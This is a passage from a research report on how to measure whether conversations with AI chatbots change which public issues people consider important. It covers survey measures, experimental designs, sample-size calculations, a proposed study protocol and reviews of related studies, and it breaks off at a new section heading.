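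Researchers can also ask people to divide a budget, for example by splitting $100 of public money among eight issues. The amounts show how much more important one issue is than another, as well as their ranking, and spending more on one issue leaves less for the rest. But people also consider what things cost and how much the government already spends. Someone who cares most about abortion law may give it nothing, because changing a law is cheap. Wlezien found that Americans' support for more defence spending fell when the defence budget rose, but they did not necessarily care less about defence. In *Preferences, Problems and Representation*, Jennings and Wlezien (2015) found that the problems people named corresponded poorly with the spending they wanted. Asking people to divide 100 points according to importance avoids the question of cost, although they may find points harder to think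 about than money.

### What people read and ask next

Behaviour can provide evidence of which issues people consider important without researchers having to ask them. Off and Trastulli note that people who prioritise an issue choose to read about it, pay more attention to what they read and remember it for longer. A chatbot study can record what users ask next or which headlines they open.

The next question in the same conversation is a poor measure, though, because first follow-ups usually stay on the subject of the previous answer, as they did in the North Rhine-Westphalia study. Someone who asks a second question about trams may only be clearing up a confusing sentence or accepting an offer from the chatbot. It would be more convincing if Marta opened a new conversation three days later and asked about air pollution unprompted. Even then, she might be curious rather than concerned. People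 who are concerned may also not ask, since people rarely search for information on a problem they already understand well. Behaviour is therefore best used to check other measures.

The Loop describes another indirect measure, the share of people who express any opinion on an issue instead of answering "don't know". Earlier research found that more people have opinions on issues the public considers important. This measure would be misleading in a chatbot study, because a user who has just read 400 words about tram funding can give an opinion on it whether or not they care about it.

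### When changes cancel out

All these measures can miss changes if researchers look only at totals. Suppose 100 people say what the city's most important problem is before and after using a chatbot:

| | Housing after | Another issue after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Another issue before | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total after | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose 20 percent of respondents choose housing in both surveys, but ten people drop it in the second and ten others take it up. At least 20 people have changed their answer, but two polls of different people would show no change. Chatbots that personalise their answers could easily cause offsetting changes like these.

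If 20 out of 100 people change their answers after using a chatbot, the chatbot may not have caused all 20 changes. People often answer the same question differently on two occasions for no particular reason. If 14 out of 100 people who didn't use the chatbot also changed their answers, only the extra six changes would suggest an effect. Researchers can learn more by checking whether each person's new answer matches the issues the chatbot emphasised to that person. But if someone mentions her son's asthma and the chatbot then emphasises pollution, a match may only show that the chatbot responded to a concern she already had. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which issues the chatbot emphasises to each person.

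Whether people share an agenda is a separate matter from what any of them thinks. One way to measure it is the probability that two people picked at random name the same issue. Suppose 40 percent name housing, 30 percent crime, 20 percent transport and 10 percent schools. The chance that the first person names housing is 0.4, and the chance that the second does too is also 0.4, so the chance that both do is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding up the same calculation for every issue gives

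0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

This probability would be 1 if everyone named the same issue and 0.25 if the four issues were tied. If a popular chatbot led 60 percent of people to name housing and reduced the others to 20, 10 and 10 percent, the probability would rise to 0.42. If personalised answers spread people out to 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, it would fall to 0.26. The measure can therefore distinguish between the two effects predicted earlier in this report.

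The probability that two people name the same issue doesn't show which issue they agree on. If housing and crime swapped shares, the result would still be 0.30. It also depends heavily on the categories. If half of those who named housing said "rent" and the other half "homelessness", and researchers counted these separately, the probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.22 with no change in anyone's views. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports a series of US surveys in which only 6.1 to 7.5 percent of people used the most common term, "inflation". If each person used one term, the probability that two people used the same one was at most 0.075. Grouping inflation with jobs and wages under "the economy" would make the same public look much more united. Researchers should therefore fix the categories before they compare chatbot users with anyone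 else.

Small samples need a correction because the formula also pairs each person with themselves. Among ten people who split 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability that two different people agree is 0.22, but the formula gives 0.30. With a thousand people, the difference is negligible.

### Testing for priming

Priming, a change in the weight of an issue, needs its own test. Suppose some people talk to a chatbot that emphasises housing and others to one that doesn't, and then everyone rates the mayor's overall performance. Researchers can fit this regression:

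overall rating = *a* + *b* × housing rating + *c* × *T* + *d* × (housing rating × *T*) + error

The housing rating measures how well a person thinks the mayor has handled housing. *T* is 1 for people whose chatbot emphasised housing and 0 for the others. Each extra point on the housing rating is associated with *b* extra points on the mayor's overall rating when *T* is 0, and *b* + *d* extra points when *T* is 1. So *d* is the change in the weight people give to housing, which should be positive if priming occurs. The coefficient *c* captures any other effect of the conversation on the mayor's overall rating, such as lowering it by putting people in a worse mood.

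If *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, two people who differ by five points on housing will differ by 1.5 points overall without the emphasis and by 2.5 points with it. The equation should also include ratings on other issues, since people who like the mayor's housing policy may like the transport policy too.

Lenz objected that people may adjust their view of an issue to fit the politician they support, so researchers have to collect the housing rating before the conversation. But if the chatbot then teaches people something that changes their view of the mayor's housing record, their earlier ratings become a worse guide to their current views, and the test may miss real priming. Asking about housing shortly before the test may also make people think about it, whether or not the chatbot does.

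### Questions that change the answer

A questionnaire itself draws attention to the issues it asks about. Someone who has just rated the mayor on housing will find housing easier to recall, and may infer that the researchers consider it important. In a chatbot study, this could hide an effect by raising the importance people give to housing in both groups, or create one if the questions change how people read the chatbot's answer.

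Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of questioning alone in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024, the team, led from Ohio State University, randomly divided 2,243 Americans into five groups. The topics were whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay legally under certain conditions, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. Some people only chose an answer from a scale. Others did the same and were then asked "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" In the remaining groups, an AI interviewer asked for people's reasons and followed up on their answers, either before the scale, after it or without any scale.

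People gave the AI interviewer more than twice as many words as they gave the fixed question, and on average 0.6 to 0.8 more reasons per topic. A typical reason came up in 24 percent of AI interviews and 14 percent of answers to the fixed question. The order of the scale and the interview also affected which reasons people mentioned. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had used the scale first, and protecting jobs if the interview came first.

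These results don't show that the interviewer gave anyone new reasons, because people who answer several questions have more chances to mention what they already think. The scale answers people gave after the interview are better evidence of an effect. People interviewed before they used the seven-point scale were about a third of a point more favourable to legal status, but there was no such shift on tariffs. When the researchers repeated the scale questions later in the survey, people the AI had interviewed after their first answer were more likely to have changed it than people who had only used the scale, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their new answers were slightly more extreme on average, but the fixed question had a similar effect.

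Austin and colleagues measured opinions and reasons, not how important people considered immigration or tariffs. Their experiment is therefore indirect evidence about issue importance, but it gives researchers good reason to be careful about probing. An AI interviewer would be a particularly awkward way to measure a chatbot's effects, because the interview is also a conversation with a chatbot, so even people who had never used the chatbot being studied would have used one.

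### Which measures suit a chatbot study?

Researchers should use the open question as the main outcome measure, with room for three to five answers in order. They should ask it before showing people any list of issues, with separate versions for the country and for the person's own life. The open question matches the situation of someone like Marta, who lets a chatbot choose the issues and might later raise them unprompted. Its results can also be compared with decades of polls and with experiments such as Bryanov's. The shared-agenda measure can use the same answers.

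Ratings or paired choices should come next, because they can detect a change too small to move an issue into someone's top five. The list should mix issues that the chatbot emphasised with some that it left out, so that people can't easily guess the purpose of the study. People should also rate how badly things are going on each issue. Choices between imaginary candidates are less suitable because they measure how much an issue affects a decision, need large samples and work only for issues on which people hold different positions. No candidate opposes clean water, so the method couldn't show that Marta had begun to worry about the pipes. The priming regression is worth adding only if the study is also about how people judge a politician or party.

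Using both open answers and ratings can also help explain an effect. If a conversation about trams leads people to name transport but doesn't change their rating of it, the chatbot has probably just brought the issue to mind. If the rating rises as well and is still higher a week later, people are more likely to have changed their view of how much transport matters.

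## Which study designs can show that a chatbot caused the change?

Suppose Marta names housing as her city's most important problem in March and the water supply in April, after a month of using a chatbot. The chatbot may have changed her mind, but a pipe may also have burst on her street, or she may have turned to the chatbot because she was already worried about the water. To measure the chatbot's effect, we would need to know what she would have said in April without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers have to estimate that from other people's answers, and the most reliable way to make chatbot users and non-users comparable is to assign people to the two groups at random.

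Researchers also have to decide whether to measure how a single answer affects its reader, how several weeks of access to a chatbot affect its users, or how changing a model that millions of people use affects a whole country. These effects can differ greatly in size. An answer that puts housing first could strongly affect its readers but barely change public opinion if few people ask the question that produces it.

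### The effect of one answer

To measure the effect of one answer, researchers can write two versions of it and show each person one at random. Both versions might tell Marta about housing, crime, transport and schools, but one begins with housing and the other with crime. Each group serves as the control for the other, as in the second New Haven experiment.

The difficulty is in making the versions differ only in emphasis. A chatbot that gives housing three paragraphs will usually also say more about it, for example that rents have doubled. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that randomly assigning messages reveals the effect of each message as a whole, but not of any single feature of it. Researchers can deal with this by putting the same facts in both versions and changing only their order, the headings and how often the text returns to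 an issue. They can also vary emphasis and facts separately, which takes four groups. The share of people naming housing might then look like this:

| | Without the fact about rents | With the fact about rents |
|---|---|---|
| Housing last | 20% | 24% |
| Housing first | 23% | 27% |

In this example, emphasis adds 3 points and the fact adds 4, whether or not the other is present. If the last figure were 35 percent instead, emphasis would work partly by getting people to notice the fact. Detecting that kind of combined effect takes about four times as many people as detecting a separate effect of the same size.

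Conversations are harder to control than single answers because the user helps to write them. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are each assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll trades insults. Similarly, two people might receive the answer that begins with housing, and then one might ask about rents for ten minutes while the other changes the subject. Random assignment still shows the effect of starting with that answer, but not the effect of a long conversation about housing. Comparing people who had that conversation with people who didn't would be misleading because people with rent problems are more likely to keep asking.

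One solution is to fix the first answer and treat the rest of the conversation as part of its effect. Another is to let people choose only from a list of replies, which makes conversations more alike but less realistic. Fresh and Shin also suggest randomising a later message. For example, the system could end its third answer with an offer, chosen at random, to say more about either housing or crime. This would directly test the kind of offer Marta accepted when she typed "yes", but only for people whose conversations lasted that long.

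Researchers can also check how the versions differ before looking at anyone's priorities. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) prints a chatbot's reply to one participant alongside the replies it would have given that person in the other conditions. Doing this for every participant's first message would show whether telling a chatbot to emphasise housing also made its replies longer, gloomier or more partisan.

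### Choosing the control group

An effect is always a difference from something else, so the choice of control group determines what a study measures.

| What the control group does | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole session, including the time spent thinking and typing |
| Chats about another topic | The political content of the conversation |
| Reads a text with the same content | The conversational format |
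| Searches the internet | Using a chatbot instead of a common alternative |
| Gets an answer with a different emphasis | The emphasis |

A control group that does nothing is easy to run but makes the result hard to interpret, because people who have just spent ten minutes on any political task may find political problems easier to recall. Having the control group chat about a nonpolitical topic controls for the effect of chatting itself. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the control group talked to a chatbot about their impressions of autumn.

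A static text is the natural control for testing whether conversation adds anything. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with a language model or read a fixed message written by one. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot that could draw on California's official voter guide with a traditional digital guide. But a chatbot user who asks follow-up questions sees different content from someone reading a guide. To keep the content the same, researchers could give each reader the transcript of another participant's conversation, though the chatbot's replies would then answer someone else's questions.

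*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) shows why it also matters when people are asked. Afterwards, 79 percent of chatbot users said the behaviour they had discussed had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent of people who read an essay. The format may have caused this difference, but participants had to remember what they thought before to judge their own change, and a friendly conversation may make people more willing to say that it affected them. Asking people to rate the behaviour's importance both before and after the chat or essay avoids relying on their memory.

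A search engine is the best control when the question is practical, because many people would use one if they didn't use a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people in the UK to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics, and the other two showed how much answers changed without research. Chatbots and search increased knowledge by about the same amount. Without the unresearched topics, the same result could have meant that neither had an effect. A study of priorities needs a similar check, since a chatbot and a search engine could both make housing seem more important.

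### Weeks of access

To study longer use, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot, or pay some existing users to stop. With the first design, they can measure the effect on people who start only because they were encouraged, and with the second, the effect of stopping on regular users. The second will become easier to run than the first as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot.

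Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers relied on participants' own reports for other assistants used outside that browser.

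The control group also stopped for a day, which was meant to make the two groups' experiences more alike so that people would be less likely to guess what the researchers expected or to drop out of one group more than the other. Even so, 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. Among those who completed it, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the one-day group had fully complied. Uneven dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. For example, if people who had lost interest in politics were more likely to leave one group, the people remaining in the two groups would have different priorities even if the chatbot had no effect.

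The study measured loneliness and social life, not issue priorities, but its results point to a problem with using the same design to study priorities. People who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person. If their priorities had also changed, the reason might have been those conversations rather than less exposure to the issues a chatbot emphasises. Restricting access measures the combined effect of losing everything the chatbot does for people and of whatever they do instead.

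Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same chatbot and changing only its hidden instructions. They built their own platform, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of the chatbot for eight weeks. One version argued against users' views on a universal basic income, which moved opinions only slightly. Every group could earn the same payments, and about 81 percent of each completed the final survey. A study of priorities could use the same design with an instruction to discuss one issue at greater length whenever it was relevant.

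Such a study would need to record how often participants saw the chatbot emphasize the issue. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the treatment group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income. The researchers then added suggested questions and an economic news story to every version of the platform, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end of the study.

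### How many people does a study need?

Suppose 20 percent of people name housing as an important problem and researchers want to detect a rise to 25 percent. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups, 0.20 and 0.25. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no effect, and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group.

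This assumes that everyone in the treatment group uses the chatbot. If researchers only encourage people to use it and 30 percent do, while nobody in the control group does, the average difference shrinks to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Detecting a rise from 20 to 21.5 percent takes about 11,500 people per group. If 10 percent of the control group also starts using the chatbot, the difference falls to 1 point and detecting it takes about 25,600 people per group.

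Researchers should compare everyone assigned to receive encouragement with everyone in the control group, whether or not they used the chatbot, then divide the difference by the gap in chatbot use between the groups. Comparing only the encouraged people who used the chatbot with the control group could bias the result, because people who respond to encouragement may be more interested in politics than those who ignore it. In the first example, 1.5 ÷ 0.3 gives the 5-point effect among people who used the chatbot because of the encouragement. This works only if encouragement has no other effect on priorities. A message saying "Ask a chatbot about the election" could make people think about the election even if they never open the chatbot, so the control group should also get a reminder about the election. The division doesn't make the estimate more precise, so the study still needs the larger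 sample.

These figures help in judging whether planned studies are large enough. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment that would divide 600 to 900 people into three groups, with no access, ordinary access, or access to a chatbot told to present several perspectives. That may be enough people to measure polarisation and policy positions, which are its planned outcomes. But even with 300 people per group, it could reliably detect a change in the share naming housing only if the change were at least about 10 percentage points.

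### What donated chat logs can add

Surveys can show that people's priorities changed, but researchers need conversation records to know what a chatbot emphasised to each person. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users used their legal right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them with survey answers. People may be reluctant to share conversations about their health or work, but researchers don't always need the text. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants ran a program on their exported history and reported only how many queries they had made. A similar program could count how many of the chatbot's answers mentioned an issue such as housing.

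People who donate their data may differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they had higher well-being. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between 425 people who donated another kind of record and 342 who didn't. But everyone in both groups had already shared their ChatGPT history, so the people most reluctant to share data were probably missing from the comparison.

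Even complete logs can't show by themselves that a chatbot caused the change, because people often ask about what already worries them. Velez and colleagues partly solved this problem by replaying, with the persuasive instructions, conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the topic would come up for each person. Researchers can then compare treatment and control groups among people for whom the topic was predicted to come up often, because the experiment can't have affected what they asked before it began.

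### When a model changes for everyone

When a company updates a popular chatbot, researchers can compare the public before and after. The simplest method is an interrupted time series, which estimates what would have happened without the event by extending the earlier trend. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) used this method to study the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow around the release of ChatGPT. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used it to study an online community around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, looking for an immediate jump in how much the community discussed each topic and a change in the trend afterwards.

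Suppose the share of people who name housing as an important issue has been rising by half a point a month and should reach 23 percent in June. A company updates its chatbot in May, and in June the share is 26 percent. The extra 3 points could be due to the update or to a rent strike in the same month. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) describes how marketing and press coverage around a launch make it hard to isolate the model's own effect. When everyone gets the new model at once, there is also no comparison group.

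Staggered changes are much more informative. Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) could compare places that had the tool with places still waiting for it. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018) studied television in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, but the outcome they measured, concern about crime, is closer to issue priorities. They used the staggered switch to digital television across Italian regions, which gave viewers many more channels. People who then watched less of the channels with the most crime news became less concerned about crime.

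If a chatbot changes for all its users at once, researchers can compare them with users of a chatbot that didn't change. For example, the share naming housing as an important issue might rise from 20 to 26 percent in the first group and from 18 to 21 percent in the second. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if they changed by similar amounts across several earlier surveys.

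Tribbia proposes comparing people who use the same updated model for different purposes. To study priorities, researchers could compare users who often asked open political questions before the update with users who mostly wrote code. They should classify people by their earlier use, because the update itself may change what people ask. Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data, where it recovered 81 to 88 percent of the built-in effect. Real users who ask about politics probably also follow the news more closely, so they may react differently to events in the same month as the update.

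Researchers also need to know when and how the chatbot's answers changed. In the 2024 election project, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, several Claude and GPT models without web access began answering differently on 3 September, and known updates did not clearly explain the change. Because models from two companies changed on the same day, it would be worth checking whether the way the researchers sent their questions had also changed. Researchers may be unable to test the old model after an update. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's political answers changed between releases, and nobody can query Grok 3 any more. Researchers therefore need to audit chatbots continuously and keep the answers.

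Comparing different chatbots may offer a bigger contrast than comparing the same chatbot a few weeks apart. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a model's judgements of presidential actions 25 days apart were closer to each other than to another model's on the same day, though these judgements were ratings rather than lists of issues.

Even with good timing, an effect in a whole population is difficult to find, because the shift estimated earlier for the US public was only about half a point. Detecting a rise from 20 to 20.5 percent would take about 100,000 people in each survey, so researchers would do better to survey chatbot users. But surveying only users wouldn't measure their influence on their neighbours. If Marta hears about the water pipes from a chatbot and tells the people next door, comparing her with them will understate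 the effect. A company could avoid both problems by updating its chatbot in randomly chosen regions a few weeks earlier than elsewhere and having researchers survey everyone in those regions.

### How long to wait

A survey taken right after a conversation may find an effect that fades within days, while waiting months may miss an effect that mattered on election day. *Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) notes that many agenda-setting studies still take their time lags from decade-old guidelines instead of testing them. *Temporal dynamics of media and communication processes* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people's earlier answers predicted their later ones less well as the interval grew. Media effects also seemed to weaken with longer intervals, but that result was not statistically significant.

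Testing for decay requires many more participants. If half of a 5-point effect disappears in a week, researchers have to detect a rise from 20 to 22.5 percent, which takes about 4,200 people per group instead of the 1,090 needed for the full effect. If the effect keeps halving every week, only about 0.3 points remain after a month. A study big enough to find an effect on the first day may therefore be far too small to show whether it lasted. Researchers need to plan for this, as Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) did in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, which used two panel experiments with 6,983 people to study how the effects of factual corrections fade.

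### What participants think the study is about

Someone who reads a long answer about housing and is then asked to name the city's most important problem may guess what the researchers want to hear. They might say "housing" to be helpful, or avoid saying it because they feel manipulated. In the New Haven experiments, researchers dealt with this well by telling participants that the study was about evaluating news programmes. Researchers studying a chatbot could similarly say that their study is about how people use AI to learn about their city.

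Researchers still have to disclose the risks to participants, and the disclosure can change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that told people a chatbot intended to persuade them and showed its instructions. The notice reduced the chatbot's estimated effect on opinions for all 60 policy issues in the study. A consent form that said "some answers exaggerate housing" might likewise remove the effect researchers want to measure. They can instead tell everyone that answers may emphasise different issues, and explain the details at the end.

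It also helps to ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Researchers shouldn't simply exclude those who guessed correctly, because the chatbot's emphasis may have made one group more likely to guess. A better check is whether the result is similar when the question about issue importance comes a week later, in what looks like a separate survey.

### Why simulated users can't replace people

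Because these samples are expensive, researchers could have a language model play the participants instead. They could describe Marta to the model, show it both versions of an answer and ask which problems matter most, then repeat this with thousands of invented voters for very little money.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain why a test on simulated users is not a real experiment. A description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves out most details about a person, and the model fills them in to fit the conversation. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may simulate a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may simulate someone less active. The two conditions then contain different people, even though they started with the same description. Similarly, a simulated Marta who reads a lot about air pollution might become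 a mother whose son has asthma. She would then call pollution important because the model had changed her life story, whereas a chatbot's answers cannot change a real voter's past.

To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things that the conversation couldn't have changed, such as their race. Suppose 40 percent of simulated voters say they have a child with asthma after the answer about pollution, and 25 percent do after the answer about cost. Real people assigned at random would show such a gap only by chance, so the 15-point difference suggests that the groups no longer match. The researchers found signs of drift in several major model families. Adding relevant details to the descriptions often reduced it, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

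Even without drift, a simulation would only predict how people respond, and researchers would need to test that prediction with real people. Simulated users are still useful for trying out a chatbot before a study, for instance to see whether it keeps following its instructions over several turns.

### A complete protocol

The following protocol tests whether the emphasis in one chatbot answer changes people's priorities for at least a week. It uses housing and crime, but any two issues would work if about a fifth of residents name each as important.

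1. Register the plan before collecting any data. The main prediction is that people are more likely to name an issue among the city's most important problems a week after reading an answer that emphasises it.

2. Ask several popular chatbots many times what voters should care about in the city. Choose two issues that each come first in some of the real answers, so that neither version is artificial.

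3. Write two answers of the same length, with the same four issues and the same facts. One puts housing first, calls it the most pressing issue and returns to it at the end. The other does the same for crime. Ask people outside the study to check that the answers are equally clear and believable.

4. Recruit about 7,900 adults. If half of a 5-point effect remains after a week, a comparison based on housing alone needs 4,200 people per group. Using the answers about both issues cuts this to about 2,100, provided that naming one issue doesn't make people less likely to name the other. Allowing for 20 percent dropout, each of three groups needs about 2,625 people at the start.

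5. A week before the chat, ask everyone to name up to five important problems in the city, among questions on other subjects. Then randomly assign people to the housing answer, the crime answer or a chat about planning a weekend trip, and pay all three groups the same.

6. Have everyone in the two election groups send the same open question and receive their group's fixed answer. Let them ask up to three follow-up questions, with the same model and instructions in both groups, and keep the transcripts.

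7. Repeat the open question straight after the chat and again a week later. Only then ask people to rate a list of issues, say how badly things are going on each, answer a few factual questions and guess what the study was about.

8. Give each person one point for naming housing and subtract one for naming crime, then compare the average scores of the two election groups. Include everyone who answers the final survey, even if they abandoned the chat, and check whether dropout differed between groups. The trip-planning group shows whether an issue gained importance where the answer emphasised it or lost importance where the answer didn't.

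9. Finish well before election day, and show everyone both answers at the end. Because equal numbers of people see each version, the study as a whole shouldn't push the city towards either issue.

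## Do people's priorities change after using conversational AI?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured which public issues people consider important after a conversation with a language model. In the large trials, Velez and colleagues instead tracked attitudes to a universal basic income and other policies, and the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured attitudes to one assigned issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The Norwegian voter survey described earlier covered how people used chatbots.

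Four studies address part of this question. A Dutch survey followed voice assistant users and measured their issue priorities, but it did not assign anyone at random. Three experiments with language models used random assignment, but they measured personal values or preferences about public spending rather than issue priorities.

### Voice assistant users in the Netherlands

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Valeria Resendez and colleagues surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands on seven days in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They grouped people by their main news channel into 112 users of Google Assistant, 126 of Facebook and 114 of the website of NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster. At that time, Google Assistant responded to requests for news by playing short items from news outlets. The software usually chose the outlets, because most users never picked their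 own. Unlike current chatbots, it could not discuss an issue or write a long answer about it.

Every day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important issues in the news. Coders classified each answer by broad topic and by specific event, so they coded "Ajax" as both sport and an Ajax football match. The researchers then compiled each day's top five issues, for the whole sample and for each channel separately, and checked whether the issues each person named were on these lists. Two questions, two coding schemes and two kinds of list gave eight comparisons.

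The outcome therefore measures how much a person agrees with other people. It can stay the same when people's priorities change, as can the probability, described earlier, that two people name the same issue.

Resendez and colleagues found that Facebook and NOS users agreed to a similar extent, while Google Assistant users tended to agree less than either group in six of the eight comparisons. They had expected NOS users to agree most, because NOS shows everyone much the same website, Facebook users to agree least, because Facebook personalises every feed, and Google Assistant users to fall in between. The estimated chance that an issue someone named was on the list ranged from about 30 to 60 percent, depending on the group and the comparison.

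Google Assistant users matched the overall list less often, and they also agreed less with one another. The first result could be because two-thirds of the people who produced the list used other channels, but that can't explain why Google Assistant users agreed less among themselves.

The pattern fits the prediction that personalised answers make people agree less about which issues matter. The researchers suggest that Google Assistant may have tailored the news to users' location and language. But people who had customised their news sources agreed about as much as people who hadn't, which casts doubt on this explanation. It is also unclear how far a user's location could change the national news in a country as small as the Netherlands.

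The bigger problem is that participants chose their own channel. People who got their news mainly from a smart speaker in 2021 were unusual, and the researchers had trouble finding enough of them. These participants may have had unusual priorities before they started using a speaker for news. The researchers adjusted for age, education, political interest and other characteristics, but not for differences they hadn't measured. They also did not record what participants heard, so they could not compare people's lists with the emphasis in the news, as McCombs and Shaw did in Chapel Hill. Participants may have picked up many of their issues from television or a newspaper.

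The inference explanation predicts that trust in a source matters, and the survey offers some evidence on this. Trust in the channel significantly predicted agreement in three of the eight comparisons, but people with more trust tended to agree less with others, and the relationship did not differ reliably between channels. This is a weak test of agenda cueing because the questions measured general trust in a channel's news rather than gatekeeping trust.

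### Values after a conversation without advice

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to a chatbot that recommends nothing affects people's values. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Three groups each talked to a different model (a version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and the fourth read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending a decision or advocating any values. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for "the main things worth weighing here". Like Marta's question about the election, this message left the chatbot to decide which considerations to raise.

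Each session had three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, wrote advice for that person and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. AI was involved only in the second round. Participants thought the study was about giving advice and assessing language models.

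The questionnaire described people with different goals and asked participants how much each one was like them, from 1 to 6. Seven descriptions in each round concerned personal goals such as independence, achievement and power. Ten concerned social goals such as security, tradition and caring for others. The main outcome was the difference between the two averages:

personal focus = average rating of the 7 personal goals − average rating of the 10 social goals

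Someone who averages 4.2 on the personal goals and 4.5 on the social ones scores −0.3. Raising every rating by a point would not change the score, so the score measures how important the personal goals are relative to the social ones.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. In the second round, personal focus rose more in the AI groups than in the group that read the fixed text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. A rise of 0.43 is equivalent to rating three of the seven personal goals one point higher. The three effects were moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations of the starting scores.

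Most of the change came from higher ratings of achievement and power, while ratings of caring for others hardly fell. Similarly, a conversation about crime might raise someone's rating of crime without changing their rating of schools, even though schools would then rank lower.

By the end of the third round, the chat groups were within 0.1 points of the control group, but their values may not have fully returned to where they started. The control group's score kept rising during that round, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. With only 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a remaining effect of 0.2 points. Still, most of the difference disappeared during the third round, which took only about six minutes.

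This rapid fading fits the memory explanation, in which the conversation briefly makes personal goals easier to recall. But the third round also introduced a new dilemma, so it's unclear whether the effect faded because time had passed or because the subject had changed. An effect on issue priorities might also last longer. In New Haven, the researchers still found changes 24 hours after the last newscast, although their participants had watched four newscasts rather than having one short chat.

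The control group also read AI-written text about the same dilemma, so reading such a text can't by itself explain the difference. But that text was fixed and restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the chatbots could bring up new ones. People in the chat groups also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second round. New considerations, extra time to think and the exchange itself could each have contributed to the difference.

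It is also unclear why the shift was towards personal goals. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial models' answers reflected the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. The chatbots may therefore have emphasised personal goals more, but the researchers did not measure how much of each conversation was about personal or social considerations. Alternatively, discussing a stranger's dilemma for several minutes may make people sympathise with that person's ambitions. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving people answers that include the same considerations but devote different amounts of space to career and family.

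All three chat groups shifted in the same direction on average, but the researchers found no sign that people within a group came to rank their values more similarly. Participants' written advice did not become more alike either, although each person's advice echoed the words of their own conversation. A chatbot could likewise make a whole population somewhat more concerned about housing without making people agree more about what matters most.

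The largest gap between this experiment and agenda-setting is that the experiment concerned values rather than issues. A value such as achievement can guide decisions in any part of life, while an issue such as housing is a particular matter of public concern. Someone who comes to value achievement more might become more interested in schools or in lower taxes, or might not change any political priority. The participants were also advising strangers about work and family, so they had no particular reason to think about the country's problems. The experiment is still relevant to agenda-setting because it shows that a chatbot can change what people say is important to them, at least briefly, without recommending anything.

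### Dividing a city's money

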